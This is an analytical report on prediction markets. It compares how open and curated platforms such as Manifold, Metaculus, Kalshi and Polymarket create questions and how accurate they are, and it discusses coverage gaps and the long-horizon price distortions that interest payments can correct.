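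Manifold also rewards questions that attract traders. According to its *Guidance for running a market*, the author earns 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders, and the company adds 20 mana to the pool for each. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the typical market about outside events had 12 traders besides its author. At those rates, the author would earn 60 mana and the pool would gain 240, more than twice the old 100-mana fee.

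These rewards created a need for gates. Moderators can separately remove a market from the rankings, stop its bonuses or unlist it. They remove coin-toss questions from the rankings because these reward luck, and they usually remove questions like "Will I eat pizza tonight?" because the author knows the answer and can trade on it. They can stop bonuses for spam such as "Will the sun explode tomorrow?", close copies of existing questions, and questions that can never resolve or could only resolve one way. Manifold's example of the last group is "Will all humans die by AI", because nobody would be alive to collect on Yes.

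An unlisted market stays online for anyone who has its address. Moderators may cancel or delete severe cases, such as a market that could directly lead to terrorism, but they have instructions to be lenient and to ask an administrator when in doubt. Manifold also lends mana to users against the bets they hold, but only in markets that are listed and ranked, are at least a day old and have more than ten traders.

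Authors have also lost some control over how questions end. They could once cancel any market and reverse its trades, but now only staff and moderators can. The early FAQ's answer of "Nothing" no longer holds either, because moderators can overturn a wrong result in exceptional cases. They can also cancel a vaguely worded market if its author has stopped using the site.

Platforms added some gates to stop abuse. Manifold users had found that they could inflate their profit records by adding money to a pool, placing a bet and then withdrawing the money. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, the company stopped such withdrawals and now releases subsidies slowly, at random times.

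### Real money at Manifold

In 2024 Manifold decided that it could not support itself on play money. Its *Why pivot*, signed with Stephen Grugett's initials, states that "Manifold isn't working as a business". Users had spent about $130,000 on mana, the site's play money, while the company was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in charitable donations on their behalf, mostly from a grant. Cash prizes could attract a larger audience, but they would also turn mana into a debt that the company owed its users. A site can freely give away play money to fund pools and bonuses, but once users can exchange it for dollars, every bonus costs the site money.

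Manifold chose a sweepstakes, a legal route that some online casinos already used. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that customers of a sweepstakes site buy points, receive prize tokens as a bonus, bet the tokens and exchange their winnings for cash. It also reports that the change would force Manifold to tighten its market rules, including a ban on cancelling markets. Chen left the company around the same time but did not give the change as his reason.

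When Manifold introduced its cash version, users could still open questions as before, but staff chose which ones would also get a cash market. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, staff favoured clear yes-or-no questions with broad appeal and an early resolution date, from authors with a good record. The author still resolved the play-money market, but only staff could resolve the cash one.

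In March 2025 Manifold told its investors that it had ended its experiment with cash markets. The legal advantage had shrunk, because American regulation had loosened and Kalshi was better placed to benefit. More importantly, few people used them, and having two currencies made the site confusing. The company, by then a team of three, planned to earn money from a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments and to become the leading site for AI forecasting.

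Stephen Grugett and Ian Phillips pursued Manifold's real-money ambitions by founding MNX, an exchange for AI-related assets that has raised $6.4 million, Digital Today reported. MNX lists contracts on the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, AI benchmark scores and the price of graphics chips, according to *Manifold spin-off MNX*. Users who want to open an unusual question about AI still have to do so on Manifold.

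Chen and colleagues found 194,347 public markets on Manifold in October 2026, about 110 per day since the site's founding. At that rate, Manifold's users create as many questions in four days as RAND published in the whole life of its site. Thousands of Manifold's questions are about their creators' own lives, such as whether the creator will finish a thesis draft by Friday, and few curated platforms would spend staff time on them.

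### Do open platforms close as they grow?

Growth explains little of why open platforms have added gates. Augur's interface now steers authors towards templates, but its gates appeared when the site was struggling to find traders. Manifold's authors no longer have the final say on their own questions, but the platform imposed its strictest controls in 2024, when its user numbers were roughly flat, and dropped staff selection when the cash markets closed. Idea Futures became more open as it grew, letting players add questions once the first fortnight had passed.

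Money explains the added gates better than growth does. Manifold required staff approval for cash markets but not for play-money markets on the same questions, which is as close to a controlled comparison as these histories offer. Growth still creates some pressure for gates, since the site also needed rules against spam and duplicates in play money, and those rules respond to the number of questions and the rewards for asking them. That pressure has led Manifold to restrict visibility and bonuses, but not the right to open a question.

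James Grugett credits the lack of a "moderation gate" with much of Manifold's success, including its business success. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his brother judged the business much more harshly in 2024. James concedes that the company has had to ban some users, though he thinks a site needs less moderation than people expect.

Low demand is a plausible explanation for the trouble that open platforms have had. In 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket took 93.3% of the trading across 40 prediction market venues, according to The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart*. Both curate their questions, but so much money has gone into them that it is hard to credit curation with their lead. Kalshi alone has raised $2.685 billion. Fireplace, one of the two businesses whose closures the article reports, sold a tool for trading on Polymarket and failed even though its customers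 had access to Polymarket's curated questions.

American law also makes it hard to let users create markets that trade in dollars, because an exchange has to certify each contract it lists. Augur avoided the requirement by having no operator, but this left it with an interface that few people would put up with. Manifold avoided it with sweepstakes tokens that confused its users. These workarounds made both products worse, which may have done more damage than the openness itself. Two larger companies, Hyperliquid and Polymarket, still had plans in 2026 to let users create markets.

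## Are forecasts on open platforms less accurate?

Nearly all the evidence comes from Manifold, because no other open platform has a long record of busy markets. On questions that appeared on several sites, Manifold has usually been less accurate than Metaculus. Compared with the large real-money markets, it has sometimes been more accurate and sometimes less. Letting users write questions probably explains little of this, because in most comparisons Manifold's traders were answering questions that someone else had written.

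### Why raw scores mislead

A platform's average score depends heavily on how many hard questions it asks. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. Suppose two platforms ask only these two kinds of question, and both always give the exact probability. On platform A 80% of the questions are easy, and on platform B only 20% are:

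A: 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.088  
B: 0.2 × 0.0475 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2095

Platform B's score is more than twice as high, although nobody could have forecast its questions any better.

Open question creation could raise or lower a site's average accuracy. A user who asks "Will the sun explode tomorrow?" raises it, because everybody gets the answer right. Curators who look for contested questions lower it. Hypermind's curated markets are on contested questions, according to its founder, Emile Servan-Schreiber. About three-quarters of its two-outcome markets were yes-or-no questions, and 62% of those ended in "no". Servan-Schreiber (2026) calculated in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* that a forecaster who always said "no" would have had an ordinary Brier score of about 0.38, much worse than that of someone who answered 50% to everything.

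The moment of scoring also makes a large difference. A forum post, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, measures Manifold's markets with a skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r))

A skill of 0 means that the prices did no better than giving every question the probability r, the share of questions that ended in "yes", and a skill of 1 is perfect. On American politics, Manifold's markets scored 0.25 three days after opening, 0.38 halfway through and 0.67 three days before the end. Any site scores much higher if the comparison uses its last prices.

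Calibration also depends on which questions a platform lists. Servan-Schreiber compared the calibration of all the markets on Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi, arguing that calibration, unlike the Brier score, is an intrinsic property of a platform. But Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied by subject. Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out an estimated 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. A platform could therefore change its overall calibration by listing more weather markets.

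Kalshi and Polymarket both curate their questions, and which of them appeared more accurate changed when researchers compared them on the same contests. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that the political scientists Clinton and Huang, who analysed markets on the 2024 American elections, found that 78% of Kalshi's markets pointed to the right outcome, against 67% of Polymarket's. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), which compares the exchanges on identical contests, Polymarket had the better score in all seven side-by-side comparisons. In one, it scored 0.084 against Kalshi's 0.094, where lower is better. Some of the reversal may come from the measure, since a count of right and wrong calls ignores how strongly each price favoured an outcome.

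### The same questions on several sites

Matched questions remove most of these problems, but they are scarce. A team comparing Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold had found only 43 questions with matching resolution criteria when it described its work on Manifund, a site where projects raise money. It was still correcting errors in its data and had no results.

A Metaculus employee compared the accuracy of Metaculus and Manifold on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, which a Manifold user's bot had copied from Metaculus. Each site's score on a question was the squared error of its forecast (the median forecast on Metaculus, the price on Manifold), averaged over the dates when both sites were forecasting. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The square roots of those scores give a typical error of about 29 percentage points for Metaculus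 and 33 for Manifold.

If the 64 questions had been independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 7,500 attempts, but they were not, since many concerned the war in Ukraine. The selection also favoured Metaculus, because the bot's owner had picked the questions by personal taste from those already on Metaculus, mainly ones in its effective altruism category or about Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions. The employee disclosed the conflict of interest and published the code.

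The matched gap of 0.023 is much smaller than the gap of 0.057 between the sites' own figures. In 2024 Metaculus reported a score of 0.111 and Manifold reported 0.168. The matched and self-reported figures cover different periods, but the mix of questions may well account for more than half of the larger gap.

*Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, describes a larger comparison. An early version charted the calibration of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, but wasabipesto was reluctant to show an overall Brier score for each site because their questions differ so much. The later version, Brier.fyi, grades equivalent markets from different sites against each other. With 931 linked markets, there was no clear winner, though Kalshi led by a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, and Metaculus was best on science.

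Manifold ranked low enough that its co-founder Austin Chen wrote that he was "slightly peeved". Chen gave the project $5,100, and Manifold's community fund had earlier granted it $3,500. Any pressure from donors would therefore have favoured Manifold, which makes its low ranking more credible. Users wrote many of the Manifold markets in this set, so it is a better test of open question creation than the 64 copied questions, but it still can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the traders.

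Servan-Schreiber's report includes newer figures from Brier.fyi for 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets with close counterparts elsewhere. On elections and geopolitics, Polymarket scored 0.163 and Kalshi 0.161. On science, technology and health, Polymarket scored 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192. Part of that difference may reflect harder questions on Kalshi, since the exchanges did not list all the same markets. Still, the 0.089 gap between these two curated sites is nearly four times the gap between Metaculus and Manifold on the copied questions.

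### Contests and elections

For two years Scott Alexander compared prediction sites with his readers on the questions in Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contest, with very different results. In *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), he reported that 508 readers had entered and that market prices were available for 61 of the questions. Those prices beat 506 of the readers. Most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders each, only months after the site had opened.

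Alexander warned that the comparison was unfair, because readers could spend at most five minutes researching each question while traders could take as long as they liked. His two statisticians thought the markets had done well mainly because people trade only on questions they know something about, while the contest encouraged readers to answer every question.

A year later Manifold opened markets on all 50 of the contest's questions, averaging about 150 participants each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Manifold's forecasts would have placed in the 89th percentile of about 3,300 entrants. A simple average of all the entrants' guesses reached the 95th percentile, and Metaculus reached the 99.5th. Manifold also did worse than the median guess of 150 entrants picked at random. Alexander was surprised enough to ask somebody to check this, because a market should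 give more weight to people who know more.

Small markets did very well in 2022, and larger ones did poorly in 2023. Luck can strongly affect results on fifty or sixty questions about a single year, because one surprise, such as an invasion or a fall in inflation, can settle several of them at once. Alexander wrote the questions both times, so neither result is evidence of how well users write them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest*, he had hoped to include Polymarket the following year to prove his view that it usually does worse than Metaculus, but he never arranged it.

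Forecasting sites can be compared on elections because they already ask the same questions. In *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, firstsigma scored several sites' forecasts from the day before the 2022 US midterm elections. Metaculus came first, followed by FiveThirtyEight, which based its forecasts on opinion polls. Manifold beat two real-money markets, Polymarket and PredictIt. In *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, arpitrage scored the same elections separately and also put Metaculus well ahead, with Manifold slightly better than FiveThirtyEight.

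firstsigma was one of Manifold's largest traders and held by far the biggest position on the Democrats winning the Senate. These bets had moved Manifold's price closer to FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which turned out to be accurate, so firstsigma put much of Manifold's success down to noise.

The same post contains two natural experiments. A research centre ran a forecasting tournament on a separate copy of Manifold, with the same trading rules but a different crowd and its own play money. The copy gave the Republicans a 74% chance of winning the Senate, while Manifold gave them 58%. The Republicans lost, and the copy finished last of all the sites. Metaculus combined the same people's forecasts in two ways. The median of recent forecasts gave the Republicans 60%, and a formula that gives more weight to forecasters with good records gave them 46%.

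firstsigma estimated that someone would need to see similar results 10 to 50 times before the ranking became statistically significant. Alexander made a similar point about the presidential election of 2024. Shortly before the vote, Metaculus and Manifold put Donald Trump's chances at about 50%, and Polymarket and the other real-money markets at about 60%. Trump won, and many people took this as proof that Polymarket was better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Alexander started from a 90% belief that 50% had been the right forecast. After the result, that belief should become

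(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88

A win is only slightly more likely if the true chance was 60% than if it was 50%, so he changed his estimate by only two points.

### Faults in Manifold's prices

Manifold's prices are biased towards "yes" when a market is new. According to the forum post on Manifold's calibration, they were about 8 percentage points too high three days after opening, 6 points too high halfway through and 1 point too high three days before the end.

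Most of this lean toward "yes" probably comes from the default opening price. Nearly all Manifold markets open at 50%, but Chen and colleagues found that only 41.9% of a large sample about outside events resolved "yes". The average market therefore opened about 7.5 points too high. Traders lowered the average price by 4.5 points in the first day, and by the end it was within a point of the share that resolved "yes". Manifold could remove much of the lean by lowering the default price, regardless of who writes the questions.

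The forum post may exaggerate the lean. Its author left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and a reader pointed out that early forecasters could not have known either fact. A question such as "Will X happen by December?" usually ends early only if X happens, so leaving out short-lived markets removes mostly "yes" answers. The author accepted the objection and planned to redo the analysis.

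Users' questions about New Year's resolutions probably contributed a lot to the lean. The site had 6,082 of these markets for 2024, and only 16% ended in "yes". Three days after opening, their skill score was −0.28, so giving every resolution a 16% chance would have been more accurate. Three days before the end, the score had risen to 0.75. Another 440 markets, mostly on shares and cryptocurrencies, came from a contest that users ran among themselves, and these scored only 0.06 three days before the end. A Metaculus moderator would probably have rejected most of the questions in both groups.

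Some Manifold markets also go stale: nobody trades on them after news that should have changed the price. The employee who compared the 64 copied questions noticed this more often on Manifold than on Metaculus. Suppose a 90-day market stays at 40% for 30 days after news has cut the real chance to 5%, and the event does not happen. The squared error on each of those days is 0.16 instead of 0.0025, which adds about 0.05 to the question's average score. If this happened on one question in five, it would explain nearly half of the gap between Manifold and Metaculus.

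Open question creation plausibly makes stale prices more common, because the same traders must watch more markets. A curated site with few visitors would have the same problem. Metaculus keeps its combined forecasts current partly by giving recent predictions more weight.

### Markets about their authors' own goals

Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 Manifold markets that 1,660 users had opened about their own lives, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The researchers compared these with markets about outside events, 4,486 opened by the same users and 6,272 by other users.

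Final prices in markets on personal goals implied that 49.4% would end in "yes", but 45.0% did, an overestimate of 4.4 points. The overestimate was 0.9 points for other users' markets on outside events. The difference shrank to 1.9 points when the researchers compared markets with the same author and a similar price. Much of the difference therefore came from other features of the markets on personal goals, such as their smaller size.

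The difference in Brier scores is much larger. To explain it, Chen and colleagues split the score into three parts:

Brier score ≈ miscalibration − separation + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the gap between prices and actual frequencies. Separation measures how well prices distinguish questions that end in "yes" from those that end in "no". Uncertainty is r × (1 − r), where r is the share of questions that end in "yes". It is the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the probability r.

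| | Own goals | Outside events, same authors | Outside events, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Miscalibration | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Separation | 0.146 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Uncertainty | 0.247 | 0.240 | 0.243 |

Poorer separation accounts for 0.044 of the 0.054 gap between the first two columns. Traders could not tell which people would keep their promises, and adjusting the prices afterwards doesn't add that information. A correction that Chen and colleagues learned from older markets improved the Brier score on newer ones by only 1.5%.

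Psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about their own plans and that onlookers are more realistic, but on Manifold the onlookers were optimistic too. During the first day, they lowered prices on outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on the author's personal goals by only 0.8 points, even though those goals also failed more often than not. For events the author would not want, such as falling ill, they lowered prices by 6.4 points.

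Most of the information that onlookers lacked was known only to the question's author. Question authors' trades accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer in markets on personal goals, compared with 9% in markets on outside events. Nearly half of the authors' contribution came on the last day, when the forecast was least useful to anyone else.

The same people's questions about outside events scored 0.051, almost the same as other users' 0.049. Their markets did badly on subjects strangers could not know about. These scores use the last price before each market closed, so they look far better than the 0.107 in the Metaculus comparison, which averaged errors over time.

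Personal markets therefore lower Manifold's average accuracy without making its forecasts of world events less accurate. The 6,150 markets are about 3% of Manifold's total, so their effect even on the average is limited. Chen and colleagues did not preregister their analysis plan, but two research assistants reproduced the main results almost exactly from the data, using their own code.

### Play money and polling

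Manifold's play money could be another reason for its weaker scores, but Hypermind's record suggests that play money need not make forecasts worse. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same amount and gets no refills, so people who forecast badly lose their influence over prices. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year. In the company's own comparison, Hypermind's Brier score was slightly better than Polymarket's and Kalshi's after adjusting for subject. Servan-Schreiber noted that the three sites' markets came from different years and very few were identical, and that only a comparison on identical questions could settle which was more accurate.

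*Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes a test on identical questions two decades earlier. Servan-Schreiber bet the economist Justin Wolfers that his play-money site, NewsFutures, could match TradeSports, then the largest real-money market in the United States. They compared the sites' forecasts of more than 200 American football games and entered both in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth.

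That amounts to a tie, but football fans follow the teams whether or not they have money at stake, so real money might matter more on questions that take hours of dull research. In the same column, Servan-Schreiber reports that Hypermind beat PredictIt by 16% and the British exchange Betfair by 17% on four political events in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote, though that is too few events to prove much.

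Unlike on Hypermind, users on Manifold can buy more play money, and question authors earn it when their questions attract traders. Someone who writes popular questions can therefore gain influence over prices without forecasting well. This is one way open question creation could make forecasts less accurate, even on well-written questions. A curated site would have a similar problem if it sold play money, and an open site could instead reward authors with something they cannot bet.

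Another difference is that Metaculus polls forecasters, while Manifold runs a market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods during the IARPA tournament. Over two seasons, more than 2,400 participants forecast events from the same list of 261, some by trading in a market and others by stating probabilities alone or in teams. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities, but the team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers had weighted and adjusted the forecasts statistically.

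Scientific American cautioned that nobody had tested a market with thousands of traders and large sums at stake. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), the tournament's markets and polls were equally good at identifying the people who later did best in an elite poll, so Manifold's list of top traders should be a useful guide to skill.

Weighting probably helped Metaculus in the 2023 contest, where its forecast took account of past performance. But weighting can't explain Metaculus's lead on the 64 copied questions, because the employee used its plain median of recent forecasts. A larger or more careful crowd is a likelier reason.

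A good crowd can be more accurate than a large market when both sites curate their questions. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that the company's Superforecasters, a panel with outstanding records, were more accurate than Polymarket on central bank decisions. The comparison used only the meetings and days for which both had forecasts. Good Judgment sells the panel's forecasts and already had a strong record on central bank decisions.

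### How much is due to open creation?

Open question creation is unlikely to account for all of the 0.023 gap on the copied questions, and it may account for none of it. Metaculus wrote all of those questions, so bad wording by Manifold's users could not have contributed. Open creation could have contributed only indirectly, by spreading traders over too many markets or by giving play money to popular question authors. A smaller crowd could produce a gap of that size on its own. On one Senate question, replacing one Manifold crowd with another moved the forecast by 16 points.

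Manifold's skill scores are slight evidence that a question's source affects how accurately it is forecast. Halfway through their lives, the site's 548 markets tagged "metaculus" had a skill of 0.50, compared with 0.37 for science and 0.32 for technology. Three days before the end, their skill was 0.79, the highest of the 100 topics in the forum post. If the tag mainly marks questions copied from Metaculus, the same traders with the same play money did better on questions that curators had approved. But traders could look up Metaculus's forecast for a copied question. Many of the copies were also about Ukraine, a subject on which Manifold's halfway skill was nearly as high, at 0.48.

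Brier scores also leave out questions worded so badly that nobody can declare a result, because the site cancels them. Chen and colleagues excluded cancelled markets from their main comparison, and a project that matches questions has to exclude any whose criteria are too vague to match. An open site could therefore have excellent scores and still waste a lot of its forecasters' time.

Measuring the effect of open question creation would take an experiment with one crowd and one kind of money, in which only the source of the questions varied. Wording is the easier part of this effect to isolate. Researchers would collect, say, 200 drafts from users and open each in two versions, one as written and one revised by an editor, then assign each forecaster at random to one version of each question. Every market would get the same subsidy and closing date, and an independent person would declare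 the results. Because both versions are about the same event, neither group would have easier questions. The researchers would compare Brier scores over the whole life of each question and count how many questions in each group nobody could resolve.

A similar experiment could show whether too many questions spread a crowd too thin. Half of the forecasters would see 100 curated questions, and the other half would see the same 100 mixed with 1,000 unscreened questions from users. Any difference in accuracy on the shared 100 would come from the extra questions. To test whether rewarding popular authors with betting money distorts prices, the platform could pay authors this way for half of the unscreened questions and give them badges for the rest.

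Neither design would show whether users choose subjects that are harder to forecast than the ones curators choose. To test that, researchers would need another group, such as a professional panel, to answer a random sample of questions from both sources. They could then check whether the main crowd fell further behind the panel on users' subjects.

The experiments would not need to be large. The results for the 64 copied questions imply that the gap between the two sites varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.045. With that much variation, the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.01 is

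(2.8 × 0.045 / 0.01)² ≈ 160

The factor 2.8 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Manifold's users create more questions than that in two days, although most would take months to resolve.

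## Which questions get asked, and which risks are left out?

Accuracy scores cover only the questions that a platform has opened, and most questions on the largest exchanges concern a few popular subjects. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), a dataset on Polymarket, counts 357,359 markets on sport, 243,242 on cryptocurrency, 46,883 on politics and 20,330 on science. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) found that sport, politics and cryptocurrency accounted for 92.4% of the $28.4 billion traded on Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Astral Codex Ten reported in January 2026 that sport accounted for 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi.

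A risk can go uncovered because nobody opens a question on it, or because hardly anyone answers the question once it is open. Curated exchanges mostly have the first problem and open sites mostly have the second, though each has some of both.

### Why football has more markets than war

Adegbenro studied 6,047 Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on African and Latin American subjects. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the exchanges listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, with about $54.4 million traded. They listed four contracts directly about Sudan's civil war, among the deadliest conflicts of the decade, with about $41,000 traded.

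Adegbenro's explanation is settlement legibility, which Adegbenro scores from 0 to 4. Half of the score depends on whether the same kind of event recurs, so that a platform can reuse its wording. A league match gets 2 points, a coup 1 and a one-off event 0. The other half depends on the evidence that settles the question. An official score or a certified vote gets 2. An act that somebody has to classify, such as whether a leader has "resigned", gets 1, and a contestable judgement, such as whether an army "controls" a city, gets 0. A question on who will win Chile's presidential election therefore scores 4, while one on whether the United States will "engage militarily" with Venezuela scores 0 or 1.

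Two AI models from different families scored 320 of the contracts independently, without seeing their subject labels or how much money they had attracted. Human coders who scored a sample blind agreed closely with the final results. The averages fall steeply from sport to war:

| Subject | Average legibility (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Sport | 3.99 |
| Elections | 3.98 |
| Politics and governance | 2.52 |
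| Foreign policy | 1.36 |
| Security and conflict | 0.67 |

Legibility can't be the whole explanation. Nigeria's 2023 presidential election was as easy to settle as any other, but it had only three contracts and about $4,600 in trading, while 18 contracts on American military action in Somalia, a subject near the bottom of the scale, drew $9.1 million. The exchanges cover African wars mainly when the United States might join. Without contracts about American military action, trading on conflict in Africa falls from $11.1 million to $0.8 million.

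Contracts that exist can't show which events failed to get one, so Adegbenro also drew up a list of 131 events from outside sources. It contained 97 elections, 17 referendums, 12 coups or coup attempts, 3 outbreaks of armed conflict and 2 cases in which a leader left office irregularly. Of these, 52 had at least one contract. Adegbenro then estimated how legibility and public attention affected the odds of a listing:

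log-odds of a listing = constant + 0.433 × legibility + 0.485 × ln(attention) + regional term

Attention here means the highest daily number of visits to the country's English Wikipedia page within two weeks of the event. Each extra point of legibility multiplied the odds of a listing by about 1.5.

Before running the test, Adegbenro set two conditions for success, and the data met neither. The p-value for the legibility effect had to be below 0.05 and was 0.056. The most legible events also had to get contracts at least 20 percentage points more often than the least legible. The gap was 10.1 points, with elections getting contracts 45.4% of the time and coups, conflicts and irregular exits 35.3%. Referendums, which are easy to settle but seldom make international news, got contracts only 11.8% of the time.

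With so few events, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 35 points or more, so the failed test is weak evidence against the theory. The test would have passed on elections and referendums alone, but Adegbenro refused to count a subset chosen after seeing the results. The safest reading is that legibility describes very well what the exchanges list, and that its effect on what they leave out is plausible but unproven.

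A question that draws enough attention can support a market even if it is very hard to settle. In June 2026, traders had staked $345 million on a Polymarket market about a peace deal with Iran when an interim agreement arrived. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the contract required a "permanent" peace, and that the parties disputed whether the agreement counted. A war that Americans don't follow closely may get no market, even if someone writes excellent terms for it.

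### How many markets are useful?

Dan Schwarz created Google's current internal prediction market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), he tried to count the Kalshi and Polymarket markets that might help people who never trade. He began with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026. Removing categories he thought were never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment, left 13,500. His company's AI tools then sorted these by whether they could help people monitor risks, interpret news, plan for new policies, check leaders' claims or learn something new. That left 6,797 markets, about 3.5% of the original number.

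Schwarz judged which markets were useful himself, and he adjusted the sorting criteria until the results satisfied him. He also discarded Kalshi's whole climate and weather category, so the final count is a poor measure of how well the exchanges cover climate risks. But even if he wrongly threw out as many useful markets as he kept, useful markets would still make up only 7% of the total.

Risk monitoring was the largest group, with 2,821 markets, $3.8 billion in trading, and a median of $82,000 per market. Examples include whether Pakistan would strike India by Friday and whether the United States would have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. Geopolitics dominated, and 199 of the markets tracked conflicts by the day or week. Schwarz argues that these markets cover dangers already in the news but don't reveal new ones, because a story has to be big before enough people will trade on it.

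Two Iran markets studied by Mancino and colleagues support this. A week before the deadline, traders put the chance of American strikes by 28 February 2026 at 17%, and the chance that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei would be out by then at 2%. Both happened. Schwarz gives a better example from June 2025, when prediction markets put the chance of American strikes on Iran that week at 58% while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. In both years Iran was already a major story.

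Health markets have done much worse. Kalshi opened in July 2021 with weekly questions about COVID-19 case numbers and vaccination. Experts had been asking for this kind of market, but trading averaged only $8,000 per market. One market was on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases for the week ending 28 December 2021. It traded at 3% one week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved "yes". Schwarz found no sign that hospitals or disease agencies ever used the prices.

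Markets on climate and natural disasters also failed to attract traders or readers, according to Schwarz. Such markets can still forecast well; he cites a study in which a prediction market forecast the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season better than other methods did. The main problem was a lack of people willing to trade, which letting anyone create questions doesn't solve.

Schwarz also found that markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of his sample. Among shorter markets, he found no statistically significant relationship. He suggests that big short-term markets may attract people who know little about the subject, or that a few rich traders may account for most of the money. Another possibility is that news settles most of the uncertainty in the last few weeks, so even a small group can find the right price.

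The result is a correlation, and subjects that attract money may also have more public information. If trading does improve long markets, though, it matters a great deal for neglected risks such as pandemics and nuclear wars. Questions about these risks span years or decades, so they would benefit more from active trading than short-term questions would. But real money gives people a reason to stay out of these markets.

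### Why a 1% risk can trade at 19%

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years, and a safe investment earns 4% a year. A "no" share pays $1 in five years with a probability of 99%. The most that a trader can pay for it without doing worse than the safe investment is

0.99 / 1.04⁵ ≈ $0.81

If "yes" shares cost $0.19, "no" shares cost about $0.81, so she has nothing to gain by betting against the event. Everyone who understands the question may agree that 19% is far too high, and it can still stay there. In general, for an event with probability p that settles in T years, and a safe return of r a year, the "yes" price can rise to

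1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ

before anyone profits by pushing it down. With a safe return of 4%, this ceiling is:

| Time to settlement | True chance 0.1% | True chance 1% | True chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| 5 years | 17.9% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 10 years | 32.5% | 33.1% | 39.2% |

A tenfold difference in risk, from 0.1% to 1%, moves the five-year ceiling by less than one point. The price can also be anywhere below the ceiling, because buying "yes" on a 1% risk is profitable only if the share costs less than a cent. A price of 18% is therefore consistent with a true chance of either 1% or 20%. The price depends on who happens to want "yes" shares.

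Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, illustrate this effect with a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months a "no" share cost about $0.96, which seems to imply a 4% chance that he would. A buyer at that price would have earned about 4.2% by holding the share until the market settled, roughly what other safe investments paid.

The researchers estimated this discount from markets in which one side had stayed above $0.90 for at least a week, and used it to correct prices. In these markets, "no" shares and other favourites were more underpriced the further away settlement was. The correction removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. But the sample left out markets in which a near-certain price later collapsed, as would happen if a disaster surprised traders. The study therefore probably overstates how safe it is to attribute the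 price of cheap "yes" shares to the discount alone.

The discount is also only a small part of why distant forecasts have worse Brier scores. In the same study, prices within 30 days of settlement scored 0.032 and prices more than 180 days away scored 0.107. Correcting for the discount improved the long-range score by less than 1%. Most of the difference came from real uncertainty, which no change in the market's design would remove.

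### Paying interest, and paying out after a disaster

Both big exchanges now pay interest on some open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025 (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). If the exchange pays the same 4% that a trader could earn elsewhere, she can pay about $0.99 for the "no" share in the five-year example, and the ceiling falls back to 1%. If she would otherwise own stocks that she expects to return 7% a year, the 4% interest only lowers the ceiling to about 14%.

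Maresca tested the effect of paying interest by having language models trade with one another in simulated markets that lasted either four days or two years. The longer wait distorted prices by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found in 1,787 real markets on Intrade, a betting exchange. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy, and the share of the traders' wealth in the market rose from 17% to 62%. Maresca acknowledges that language models may behave more rationally than human traders. Nobody could yet check the result on real markets, because no market lasting more than about eighteen months had opened and settled since the exchanges began paying interest.

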